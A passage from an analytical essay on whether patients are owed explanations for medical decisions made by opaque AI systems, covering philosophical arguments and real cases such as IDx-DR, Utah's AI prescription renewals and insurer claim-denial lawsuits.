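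This shows that a decision should fit the patient's values, but not that she has to see that it does. To support the second claim, Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a doctor who has known a patient for thirty years. He picks the treatment that suits her best and tells her to trust him. She has good reason to believe him, but he has still taken over a decision that was hers to make. He owes it to her to explain how the treatment serves what she cares about.

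A machine can take over a decision in the same way. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, used Watson for Oncology to show the danger of building fixed and hidden value judgements into a system. Any ranking of cancer treatments trades off length of life against suffering, but the patient sees only the ranking. For the woman with lung cancer, surgery might improve her chance of being alive in ten years and reduce her chance of being alive next month. No breathing test can show whether that risk is worth taking. Whoever defined a correct decision during training, perhaps the engineers, built their own answer to that question into the 0.82.

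McDougall proposes value-flexible AI, which takes account of each patient's goals. Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that this is enough. A questionnaire that covered everything a patient might care about would be impractically long, and a short one could miss something that matters to the patient, such as an expected grandchild.

They also think it isn't enough to know what a system is designed to maximise. Alice's doctor knows that much about his algorithm, but he doesn't know whether it advised against chemotherapy because it predicted severe discomfort or because it predicted that she would die before the birth anyway. Either reason might change Alice's mind, but the doctor can't tell her which it was.

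One reply to McDougall is that a patient can reject a ranking that ignores her values, because the ranking is advice rather than a decision. This is a reasonable defence of assistive systems, but it doesn't apply under sole reliance, where the system's output is the decision.

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, reach a similar conclusion from the ideals of patient-centred medicine. They assume that some systems will become more accurate than doctors, who will then generally be obliged to follow them. In their example, such a system uses hundreds of variables to estimate that a patient called Mary has a 92 per cent risk of developing an aggressive breast cancer. No scientist can explain the pattern it found. When Mary asks why her risk is so high, her doctor can only tell her how accurate the system is. In a second version, the system rates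 removing both breasts much more highly than the treatment Mary would prefer. The doctor can describe the side effects of each, but can't tell her why her preferred treatment is unlikely to succeed.

Bjerring and Busch see no obvious conflict between black boxes and treating patients as persons with values of their own, because doctor and patient can still discuss those values and choose another treatment. They think the conflict is with treating the patient as a partner who shares in deliberation. This concession may weaken an argument from dignity, which is more about being a person than about being a partner, but it applies only where a doctor can depart from what the system recommends. Under sole reliance on the system, the lung cancer patient could discuss her values with her surgeon, but this would not change the refusal.

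Mary may not need to know why her risk is so high to make a good decision. If the 92 per cent figure is accurate, it is the figure she needs when considering preventive treatment. An explanation would help if it showed her how to reduce the risk or gave her reason to doubt that the figure applied to her. Otherwise, it might satisfy a natural wish to understand without affecting what she should do.

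Muralidharan and colleagues largely avoid this problem, because they don't think the patient needs to know how the algorithm reached its recommendation. In another version of Hal's case, an algorithm recommends palliative care largely because he plays badminton, which was correlated with that recommendation in its training data. If Hal found out, he might reject advice that suits him. They think he should instead hear good reasons for palliative care, such as that he loves food and chemotherapy would cause nausea and mouth sores. They add that it isn't paternalistic to withhold irrelevant information that might distract or alienate a patient.

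This is the most doubtful part of the argument. Hal might reasonably think that a system influenced by badminton is a poor guide to cancer treatment, so the information is not obviously irrelevant. It is also odd for an argument against paternalism to let doctors decide which facts might upset him. The good reasons must also be able to affect the decision. With Justifiable AI, the doctor and patient can reject a recommendation if the reasons for it are unconvincing. Under sole reliance, nobody can, and the hospital would refuse the operation whether or not anyone found a good reason for it.

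### Consent and later explanations

Kim and Routledge's *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (2021) is mainly about companies that process people's data, but it takes its model from medicine. A patient who consents to an operation consents to what the surgeon has described, so informed consent already involves an explanation beforehand. Kim and Routledge argue that informed consent also gives people a right to explanations afterwards. Because a company can't fully predict how a learning system will use people's data, their consent is incomplete unless the company also gives them reason to trust it when something unexpected happens. One way to do this is to be ready to explain itself later.

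Kim and Routledge distinguish two rights to an explanation. People whom a system has harmed or wronged have a right to a remedial explanation of what happened and why. Compensation is not enough, because people can't put a mistake right without knowing what it was, and a genuine apology includes an explanation. People who have suffered no harm still have a right to an updating explanation of how a company has used their data, so that they can decide whether to keep trusting it. They compare these people to patients who agreed to have tissue removed and should be able to refuse its later use in research.

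They illustrate what a company might explain with a simple scoring formula:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

Each x is a fact about the person, and each β is that fact's weight in the formula. A general explanation lists the largest weights, while an explanation of one person's score lists the largest products of weight and fact. The two lists can differ because a moderate weight can have a large effect on the score of someone with an extreme value, such as very poor lung function. Kim and Routledge acknowledge that such explanations are harder to give for neural networks.

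Applying their argument to the lung cancer case takes some care, because they accept that a right to explanation loses much of its basis where consent isn't necessary. A surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate on her, but hospitals don't normally ask for consent *not* to operate. If the hospital asked her beforehand whether a computer could decide, and she agreed, then it should be ready to explain the decision afterwards. If it didn't ask, she has a more basic complaint than the lack of an explanation. An unconscious patient in an emergency cannot consent, so this argument gives her little protection, although her worth is the same as anyone else's.

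Kim and Routledge's claim that later explanations have a unique role in building trust is the weakest step in their argument. Independent audits and approval by regulators can also make trust reasonable, and they mention approval by the US Food and Drug Administration as an assurance. They could reply that an injured patient does not learn from an audit what happened in her case. That is a good defence of remedial explanations, but a weaker one of updating explanations for people who have suffered no harm.

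### What the patient could ask for

Each argument would give the lung cancer patient a claim to something different.

| Argument | Who owes the explanation | What they would have to explain to her | Does it depend on dignity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful and effective care (Chan) | Her surgeon | Why he advises against surgery, including the main factors in her case | Partly |
| Deliberative agency | The hospital and the people behind the system | Reasons against surgery that she can evaluate and dispute | No, although the comparison with lying is close to Kant's idea of dignity |
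| Informed self-advocacy (Vredenburgh) | The hospital, or an insurer that refuses to pay | Its rules for refusing surgery, the reasons for them, and how she might satisfy them | No |
| Justification to the patient (Muralidharan and colleagues) | Her surgeon | How going without surgery fits her own priorities | No |
| Patient-centred care (Bjerring and Busch) | Her surgeon | Why the system predicts that surgery would go badly for her | No |
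| Consent and trust (Kim and Routledge) | The hospital, if she agreed to let the system decide | How it used her data and, if it harmed or wronged her, what happened and why | No |

None of these arguments entitles the patient to the whole calculation behind the 0.82. Only Chan's explicitly relies on dignity, and its point about effective care would hold without it. The others appeal to agency, fairness, well-being, autonomy or trust. Someone who agrees with Macklin that dignity is a useless concept could therefore still think the hospital owed her an explanation.

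But most of these alternatives work best for patients who can make plans, weigh options or give consent. Isaiah Haastrup, the infant on a ventilator, could do none of these things, so his own ability to deliberate can't explain why the hospital would owe his parents reasons. Equal rank explains this better if infants have it too, because someone else can then claim a hearing for them. Vredenburgh's argument is the easiest to combine with this idea, since she already expects institutions to provide advocates for people who need help making their case.

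## Is there a right to explanation, given that doctors' own decisions are often opaque?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it relieves pain, and psychiatrists still cannot explain why lithium steadies people's moods. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London cited both drugs to argue that opacity is a routine part of medicine, so it cannot by itself disqualify a computer system. He contrasted medicine with structural engineering, where an engineer can calculate from the properties of steel how much load a bridge will bear, and can explain the design. Medicine is a much less complete science, and doctors often have better evidence that a treatment works than they have for any theory of why it works.

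Aristotle similarly observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that someone who knows only that chicken is healthy will do more good than someone who knows that light meats are healthy but not which meats are light.

If London is right, premise 2, that respect for a patient's dignity requires reasons, sets a standard that ordinary medicine has never met.

### Why a drug works and why a doctor chose it

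Chan replies that a psychiatrist who prescribes lithium knows a good deal about her own decision. She knows that her patient has unstable moods, and she can look up the trials, check whether the participants resembled him in age and sex, and see how many of them improved. A doctor who passes on a black box's recommendation may know how likely the treatment is to succeed, but not which facts about the patient led the system to recommend it. Even a list of the system's inputs would not help much, because the doctor could not tell which of them affected the recommendation. Chan admits that knowing the main factors would not be an adequate explanation, but thinks it would be a first step towards one.

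The psychiatrist cannot say why lithium works, but she can say why she chose it for this patient. In the lung cancer case, doctors understand how surgery removes a tumour, but nobody can tell the patient why she should not have it, which is what she asked. Lithium is therefore a poor precedent for accepting the 0.82 without an explanation.

London's supporters can point out that if a black box recommended lithium, the psychiatrist could read the same trials and prescribe it for the usual reasons. Chan agrees, but classes this as using the system as a co-pilot, since the psychiatrist has confirmed the recommendation herself. The harder cases are recommendations that no published trial supports. A system might combine small pieces of data from many sources and pick a drug that researchers have tested only on people with a different illness. If the two illnesses are similar enough for the doctor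 to judge that the drug would probably work, she is again using the system as a co-pilot. If they aren't, Chan thinks the doctor would not be confident enough to recommend the drug.

Chan is right about lithium but may underrate how much a record of success can justify. Much of the justification for prescribing lithium is the record that people with the illness did better on the drug than without it. Suppose researchers took 1,000 people with early lung cancer and randomly assigned half to have surgeons choose their treatment and half to have the system choose. After five years, 370 of the surgeons' patients and 400 of the system's are alive. Following the system would then be rather like taking lithium. Nobody could say why it helps, but the surgeon could truthfully tell the woman that people with her disease live longer, on average, when the system chooses.

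Without such a trial, the case for relying on the system is weaker than the case for relying on lithium. Chan's imagined objector claims that a recommendation based on large datasets is at least as reliable as one based on lithium's trials, but a large amount of data doesn't make up for the lack of random assignment. If surgeons operated only on their fittest patients, the records would show that people who had surgery lived longer, even if the surgery did nothing for them.

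Even after a successful trial, she would be worse off than the psychiatrist's patient in one way. He can check whether he resembles the people in the lithium trials, and he can object that he has never had a manic episode or that the trials excluded people with his kidney disease. She is grouped with people who score above 0.8, and only the system can produce that score. If a smudge on her scan caused it, neither she nor her surgeon is likely to notice.

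### Are doctors any easier to understand?

Chan assumes that the psychiatrist knows why she chose lithium. In practice, patients often differ from the people in trials, and doctors draw on experience to adjust for age or other illnesses. Two equally qualified doctors may adjust differently, and neither may be able to say exactly why.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that human decisions are often far from transparent. They worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because the critics overestimate how transparent people are.

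*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers were asked to pick the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had made any difference. A surgeon may be just as unaware of his own reasons. He may tell a patient that he won't operate because her lungs are too weak, and believe it, when he was really swayed by a death on his operating table the week before.

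Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the objection roughly as follows:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, then it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.

Hill attacks the second premise, which does look weak. If a surgical robot carried no more germs than surgeons' hands, that would not show that the robot was clean enough, because the surgeons' hands may be too dirty as well.

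Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. In medicine there is a fairly practical case for this. A surgeon with a mistaken belief about lungs harms his own patients, but a system with the same flaw may harm patients in every hospital that bought it. Colleagues can watch for ordinary human failings such as tiredness and haste, but few people would have guessed that a model was picking up traces of an X-ray machine. Hospitals can also sometimes buy a readable scorecard instead of an opaque model, while they have no way to hire surgeons whose reasoning is fully visible.

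The machine, however, is easier to test. Engineers can run it on ten thousand old cases overnight, or change one entry in a patient's record and see how the score changes. No surgeon could assess ten thousand cases as a test, and a surgeon shown the same case twice might remember it. If the purpose of transparency is to catch mistakes, it may be reasonable to demand less transparency where testing is easier.

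The patient wants reasons, and a surgeon's reasons can be useful to her even if they are rationalisations. "Your lungs are too weak" may not be what led him to decide against operating, but it can still be a good justification for the decision. Once he has said it, he has to defend it. If she shows him a normal breathing test, he must find a better reason or change his mind. She can therefore hope to argue him out of the decision, even if neither of them ever learns what first led him to it. A surgeon who has to follow the system's 0.82 can think up reasons just as easily, but showing that they are bad doesn't help her, because he must follow the score anyway.

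### The symmetry thesis

Some surgeons do not listen to their patients. One could remove the double standard by asking more of doctors rather than less of machines. The philosophers who base a right to explanation on deliberative agency take this approach. They reject what they call the asymmetry thesis, that patients have a special claim to an explanation because a machine made the decision. They defend a symmetry thesis instead, which holds that whether a decision is objectionable depends on what was decided and how well it was justified, regardless of who or what made it.

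Defenders of symmetry imagine an overworked doctor who phones a patient and tells him, without further explanation, that he has heart problems and needs surgery. The patient has much the same complaint as he would if a computer had sent the message. People happily let software choose their music or their route across town, so automated decisions are not wrong in themselves. Since there are always people behind a system, defenders of symmetry prefer to speak of "dominantly automated" and "dominantly human" decisions. If people demand explanations more urgently from machines, it is because they usually understand machines less well than they understand each other.

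The five-step argument is compatible with this. Its third premise concerns black boxes rather than machines in general, and a patient can get reasons from a readable scorecard even though it is no more human than a neural network. According to the symmetry thesis, a person can also fail the patient in the same way, as when a surgeon refuses to operate because of a feeling he cannot put into words.

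Requiring doctors to give reasons for treatment still leaves room for the intuition that good doctors and nurses often rely on. An experienced nurse may sense that a baby is getting worse before the monitors show it, and it would be foolish to ignore her because she can't explain how she knows. She usually calls a doctor, who examines the baby and orders tests before deciding on treatment. The results give them reasons they can share with the parents. A hospital could likewise treat a score of 0.82 as grounds for examining the patient's heart and lungs more closely. If there is no time for tests, a doctor may have to act on instinct alone, so anyone who accepts symmetry would have to allow a doctor to act on an unexplained output in a similar emergency.

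People who care about dignity may think that symmetry leaves something out. Under the rough test based on Waldron's idea of equal rank, someone responsible must consider the patient's own circumstances and answer for the result. A machine could give her excellent reasons without anyone having done so. Defenders of symmetry can reply that a right to explanation lets her hold the people behind the machine responsible, but those people may not have known about her until she complained.

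### Does an automated system have reasons to give?

Taylor accepts that explanations of automated decisions would be valuable but doubts that people have a right to them. Rights impose burdens on others, so the value of explanations isn't enough to establish a right to them.

Taylor begins by asking what sort of explanation would be worth having. Finding something that made a difference to an event at least partly explains it. If a window would not have broken unless someone had thrown a rock, the rock helps explain why it broke. How much detail people need depends on what they want to do with it. Suppose a bank turns down a woman's mortgage application because she has no long history of loans. Knowing this helps her improve her chances next time. To judge whether the decision was fair, she also needs to know why the bank cares about loan history. A long history may be a sign that people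 use credit responsibly, or merely that they are well off.

Taylor then raises three problems for a right to explanation. For complex systems, it may be impossible to find out what made the difference to a decision. Systems also have no motives, so asking one for its reasons is like asking a cloud why it rained on you. And if institutions had to give reasons for everything their systems do, they would face much more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever did.

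The first problem isn't always serious. Engineers who have the lung system's weights can enter a better breathing test result in the patient's record, run the network again and see whether the score falls. They couldn't try every combination of changes, but they might well find one that affects the score. They still wouldn't know why weak lungs should count so heavily against surgery, which is closer to Taylor's second problem.

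The comparison with a cloud is misleading, however, because somebody chose to put the system in charge. Taylor considers the idea that a system has reasons "by proxy", namely those of the company or institution that uses it, and answers that institutions often keep these hidden as well. That is true, but institutions can also disclose them. If a hospital has a view on why weak lungs should rule out surgery, it could at least publish it.

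The third problem is less troubling in medicine than in banking. According to Chan, the American Medical Association's code of ethics already gives patients a right to ask about their health and recommended treatment, and to get answers from their doctor. Requiring a hospital to give reasons would mostly hold it to what doctors already say they do.

Taylor's examples mainly concern mortgages and YouTube recommendations, but Taylor explicitly extends the argument to health care. Taylor agrees with London that demanding explanations for all automated clinical decisions is misguided, and proposes judging systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, for example, that is enough to object to it, however it works internally. Taylor compares this approach with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than on what misogynists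 think.

Outcomes are a good guide for a hospital deciding whether to keep a system, but they are much less useful to the woman with lung cancer, who has to decide this week whether to look for another surgeon. If she goes without the operation and dies in two years, nobody will know whether it would have saved her. Similarly, if nobody with a high score has surgery, the hospital can't learn how such patients would have fared with it unless it runs a trial.

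Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect individual autonomy, and one of Taylor's own examples shows the problem. If an insurer rejects an applicant because of an existing illness, she can't change the illness, but knowing the reason lets her look for a different insurer or vote for a different healthcare system. Figures on how the insurer generally treats its customers might help her decide how to vote, but she wouldn't learn from them what to look for in another policy.

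### Do patients need a right to explanation?

Karlan and Kugelberg argue that there is no right to explanation in most cases or for most kinds of explanation. They discuss a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system of automated decision-making. Public reason is the idea that institutions with power over people should justify their actions in terms that all reasonable citizens could accept. Karlan and Kugelberg argue that such rights are unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from them.

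Medical examples of each complaint are easy to find. The lung cancer patient might not need an explanation if a second surgeon assesses her. If she asks exactly what produced the 0.82, there may be nobody who can tell her. If she suspects that the system disadvantages women, she will learn more from comparing men's and women's results than from an explanation of her own score.

Karlan and Kugelberg also see no good reason to require more justification for automated decisions than for similar ones in science policy. Governments limit the amount of lead in drinking water using statistics that few people could follow, and hardly anyone claims a right to a personal explanation. But the limit on lead is the same for everyone, whereas the decision not to operate applies to one woman, who has asked what about her led to it.

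Their point about bureaucratic decisions applies most directly to decisions like an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment, and less to a doctor's advice, which a patient can discuss and reject. The lung cancer case is closer to the insurer's refusal, because the hospital's rules have made the choice of treatment an administrative decision.

A hospital that can't explain a black box's output can still avoid letting the black box decide, so the complaint about impossibility does not show that the hospital may do as it likes. Someone who has spent borrowed money may be unable to repay it, but that doesn't make it acceptable to borrow without any prospect of repaying. Similarly, a hospital that knows it owes patients reasons should consider this before giving the decision to a system that can't provide any. This reply works only if patients are entitled to reasons, so it can't replace an argument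 for premise 2.

Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that an individual decision was unjustified, but they think this happens too rarely to support something as weighty as a right. It may happen more often in medicine than they suppose. A second opinion is a useful check as long as the hospital takes it seriously. But a hospital that believes the system is more accurate than its surgeons may conclude that a second surgeon who favours an operation is wrong. To persuade it otherwise, the patient might have to show why her score was so high, for instance that the system had responded to a mark left by the scanner. The hospital can't reserve explanations for patients who need them, because it can't tell from a score of 0.82 whether that score is justified.

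### When better explanations mean worse decisions

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) question whether informed self-advocacy, the interest Vredenburgh appeals to, can support a general right to explanation. They argue that an explanation serves this interest only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (others can check it independently). They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria rather than set them in advance, and that this is true of people as well as AI systems.

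If a hospital uses the scorecard for lung surgery, it can easily explain a refusal, and anyone can check the points. An experienced surgeon might make better decisions by considering things the scorecard leaves out, such as how breathless the patient was after walking from the waiting room, and weighing them in ways he can't fully describe. The hospital could make his decisions easier to check by letting him consider only what he can write down and a colleague can confirm, but some of his patients would then get worse decisions. The same might happen if the hospital replaced a neural network with the scorecard.

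Cordasco and Véliz list healthcare among the areas where opaque algorithms affect people's lives, and their argument seems to apply to clinical decisions at least as well as to bureaucratic ones. An insurer's exclusions are criteria written down in advance, so the insurer can explain a refusal without making its decisions any worse. Diagnosis and treatment choices are often much more open-ended. If Cordasco and Véliz are right, self-advocacy gives patients a stronger claim to an explanation from their insurer than from their surgeon.

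How much accuracy a hospital would lose in this way is a factual question, and the answer may differ from one illness to another. Even a large loss would not rule out every claim to an explanation. Cordasco and Véliz accept that legality, fairness or trust sometimes entitles people to explanations that meet a demanding standard. They don't include dignity among these reasons. Defenders of dignity could try to add it, but they would then have to say whether a patient's equal worth entitles her to an explanation even if providing such explanations means more patients die.

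Hospitals cannot avoid the conflict by offering justifications instead, because if the reasons that patients receive can change decisions, they will sometimes change them for the worse. A surgeon could rely on his intuition and afterwards look for considerations that a colleague can check. If he may follow his intuition whether or not he finds any, he loses no accuracy, but the considerations make no difference to what happens to the patient. If he must change his mind when he finds none, he will sometimes give up a correct intuition. Chan's co-pilot rule and Muralidharan and colleagues' Justifiable AI lose accuracy in the same way.

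## When does a medical decision rest solely on a black box?

The five-step argument only forbids sole reliance, and hospitals rarely announce that a computer now makes their decisions. There is nearly always a clinician somewhere nearby. Two questions help to show whether that clinician makes any difference:

1. If only the system's output had been different, would the decision have been different?
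2. Did any human have the information, time and authority to decide otherwise on grounds of their own?

A medical decision rests solely on a black-box system if the system's output settles the decision and the clinician has no authority to depart from it. The first condition alone would include too many cases, because a single blood test often settles what a doctor prescribes, and nobody thinks the laboratory has replaced her. The second alone would also include too many, because a nurse who has to follow a printed protocol may have no authority to depart from it, even when no computer is involved.

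### Three versions of the lung cancer case

Suppose first that no clinician is involved. The system scores the patient from her records and sends her a letter refusing the operation. The decision clearly rests on the system alone, because a score of 0.2 would have led it to offer her a date for surgery instead, and nobody could have stepped in.

In the original version, a surgeon gives her the news, but the hospital's rules stop him from assessing the case. The hospital could let him overrule the system without changing much. Suppose he has two minutes per patient, sees only the score, and must defend every disagreement to a committee. Without her scan, or time to read it, he has no grounds to overrule the score, so it still determines whether she has the operation, though his signature may affect whom she can sue.

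Even a surgeon with plenty of time may feel obliged to sign. Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor should defer to a more accurate and knowledgeable system, as a general practitioner defers to a specialist. They suggest that this obligation may be stronger for junior doctors, who may have less information, and that something might override it, such as a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted treatment. If they are right, a conscientious doctor could rely solely on the system even if no rule forces him to.

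In the third version, the surgeon examines the patient, studies her breathing tests and finds it a close call. The score of 0.82 leads him to decide against operating, and a score of 0.2 would have led him to operate, so the answer to the first question is still yes. But he could have decided otherwise on his own grounds, so he isn't relying solely on the score. He can tell her why her case was close and which results worried him. He can't explain the score's contribution, which is awkward for a defender of the argument because the score settled the decision, but the five steps still permit it.

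A "no" to the second question shows sole reliance, but a "yes" doesn't rule it out, because the test covers only whether somebody could have judged the case. A surgeon with enough time and the full file may still glance at the score and sign.

### Screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Early treatment works best, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which checks images of the retina for this damage in a family doctor's office. It was the first diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to work without a clinician also interpreting the image.

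Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, reported the trial behind that decision. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes, but no known eye disease, at ten primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. The system then reported whether it had detected more than mild disease, or that the pictures weren't good enough. Certified photographers separately took wider photographs and retinal scans of the same people, and expert readers graded these without seeing the system's results. The researchers could compare the two sets of results for 819 people:

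| Experts' grading | System flagged | System cleared |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease (198 people) | 173 | 25 |
| Mild disease or none (621 people) | 65 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2 per cent and specificity 90.7 per cent, against goals of 85 and 82.5. The sensitivity result is less certain than it looks, because its 95 per cent confidence interval extended below the goal, to 81.8, and the formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75. IDx, which makes the system, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the system beforehand and denied IDx access to it until the data were final.

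If the system flags a patient, she should see an eye specialist, who examines her before anyone treats her, so her treatment doesn't rest solely on the system. If the system clears her, she goes home, and the usual advice is to have another check in a year. This negative result meets both parts of the test, because a different output would have sent her to a specialist and the practice doesn't need anyone who can read the photographs.

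*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes the system as identifying people who need a specialist, rather than making a final diagnosis. That is fair for positive results, but for the 25 people whom the system wrongly cleared, the result would have been final until their next examination. Most of them were probably in no immediate danger. The system missed one of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, or four of 51 if one also counts swelling visible only on the scans. It also looks for only one disease, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimated that about two of the 819 people might have had glaucoma and gone without a referral.

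IDx-DR is less clearly a complete black box. It has separate detectors for the tiny bulges, bleeds and fatty deposits that specialists look for, and another algorithm combines the detectors' results. Most of the detectors are neural networks, so nobody can follow them in detail. Still, a specialist could check a picture marking the lesions they had found, but not a bare "not detected". Developers have continued to test systems for this role. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) evaluated AEYE-DS in three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients.

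European hospitals can buy systems that report on some chest X-rays without a radiologist. One of them, ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a European certificate in 2022 to report on X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence. Radiologists report on the rest. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran it on past X-rays of 1,529 patients in Denmark. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, including one that the researchers classed as critical. When most patients are ill, a system that catches 99 per cent of abnormal X-rays may therefore still be wrong about one in thirteen of those it clears, as ChestLink was about 10 of 130.

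In England, Skin Analytics' DERM system assesses close-up photographs of suspicious moles. Hospitals can use it to discharge patients whose moles it classes as harmless, without a dermatologist looking at them. As with the eye test and the X-rays, only the all-clear rests solely on the system. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service, conditionally recommended DERM while researchers gather more evidence.

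### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) described the state's programme as the first known American effort to rely solely on AI for renewals. That description matched the programme's planned direction more closely than how it worked at the time. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Utah had to waive legal requirements to allow the programme, and that the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene.

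The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for a system that renews prescriptions. A patient sends the company Doctronic a photograph of her pill bottle or its label. The system checks it against a prescription database and asks her about side effects, other drugs and recent tests. It may renew a prescription for up to 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. If her case is complicated or her information conflicts, it passes her to a doctor.

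The agreement reduces human review in phases. In phase one, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the system sends each renewal directly to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews it afterwards. In phase three, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. A doctor who reviews a renewal afterwards can phone the patient, but she had no chance to decide otherwise before it was sent, so approvals from phase two onwards appear to rest solely on the system.

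Doctronic could point out that the pharmacist knows a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor. That is a real safeguard, but a pharmacist who sees a familiar drug at a familiar dose may have no reason to ask what the patient told the system about her dizziness. The patient can also ask for a human at any point, but she is unlikely to when she has just received the renewal she wanted.

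In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which said it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, called on the state to suspend the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. The state later tightened the requirements for phase two. Doctronic had originally needed 250 cases in total, but according to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* it now needs 250 filled prescriptions in each group of drugs and the Office's approval. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list. Doctronic's first term was due to end in October 2026, and the Office would have to decide whether to extend it.

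TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results after five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the other 9 per cent. Out of 1,000 requests, doctors would hold up about 65 renewals that phase two would send straight to the pharmacy. In an earlier update, on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the Office reported that Doctronic itself had rated its system's disagreements with doctors as no worse than a minor-to-moderate risk. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

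The doctors in phase one clearly did more than sign the renewals. But they judged each one from information the system had gathered, so they would not know about a symptom it had failed to ask about. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the patient's existing health record. With that access, a reviewer could check the information the system gathered as well as its conclusion.

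A doctor's name appears on every refill, even when doctors have only set the system's protocol and none has approved that particular refill. The named doctor might be accountable for a phase-two renewal, but she would not have considered the patient's own circumstances, so the renewal would fail the rough test based on Waldron's idea of equal rank.

Renewals are nevertheless a weak example of a decision without reasons. An earlier doctor chose the drug, presumably for reasons he could give, and the patient's answers may show that nothing has changed. Some renewals also matter little. The list includes vitamin C, although it also includes apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding.

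Utah has since gone further. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a system from Nolla Health began choosing new acne treatments there in October, using facial scans and medical histories. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued. After that the system issues them by itself, so there will be no earlier doctor's reasons to rely on. The pilot covers only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

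### Insurers' refusals

The American cases that have caused the most anger involve insurers. In 2023 ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that doctors at Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx had compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off on refusing the mismatched claims in batches.

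If the report is accurate, the doctors had authority but far too little time, and the refusals rested solely on the program. But the program may not be a black box. Cigna says PxDx is simple sorting software rather than AI, and anyone can understand a list of accepted diagnoses. Cigna also says the program doesn't deny anyone care because it reviews claims after treatment, though a patient may still face a bill.

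Patients sued Cigna in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue, including claims that Cigna had broken the terms of plans under which a medical director was supposed to decide what was medically necessary. The judge found that these allegations, if true, would support a claim, but did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had failed to read the files.

The case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, which compares a patient with past patients to estimate how long she will need care after leaving hospital. Families of people insured by UnitedHealth's Medicare plans for older Americans allege that the company used these estimates to stop paying for patients' nursing care against their doctors' advice. They also allege that it pressed employees to keep stays close to the prediction. If so, those employees may have had the files and the time to read them, but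 little authority to disagree. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps to plan care and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. The contract claim comes close to the two-part test, since under the plan documents clinical staff and physicians were to make the decisions.

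Reports of the lawsuit often repeat its allegation that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. The figure comes from the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The lawsuit also claims that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Those patients probably have the strongest cases, so the high reversal rate is worrying but can't show how often the tool is wrong about everyone else.

### When reviewers stop judging for themselves

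A clinician's review can become a formality even when nobody hurries or threatens the clinician. In *Ethics of AI in Radiology*, Goisauf and Cano Abadía (2022) discuss how automation bias can lead people to overlook a system's failures. They add that the danger may be greatest where resources are scarce, since there may be no local radiologist to overrule the system.

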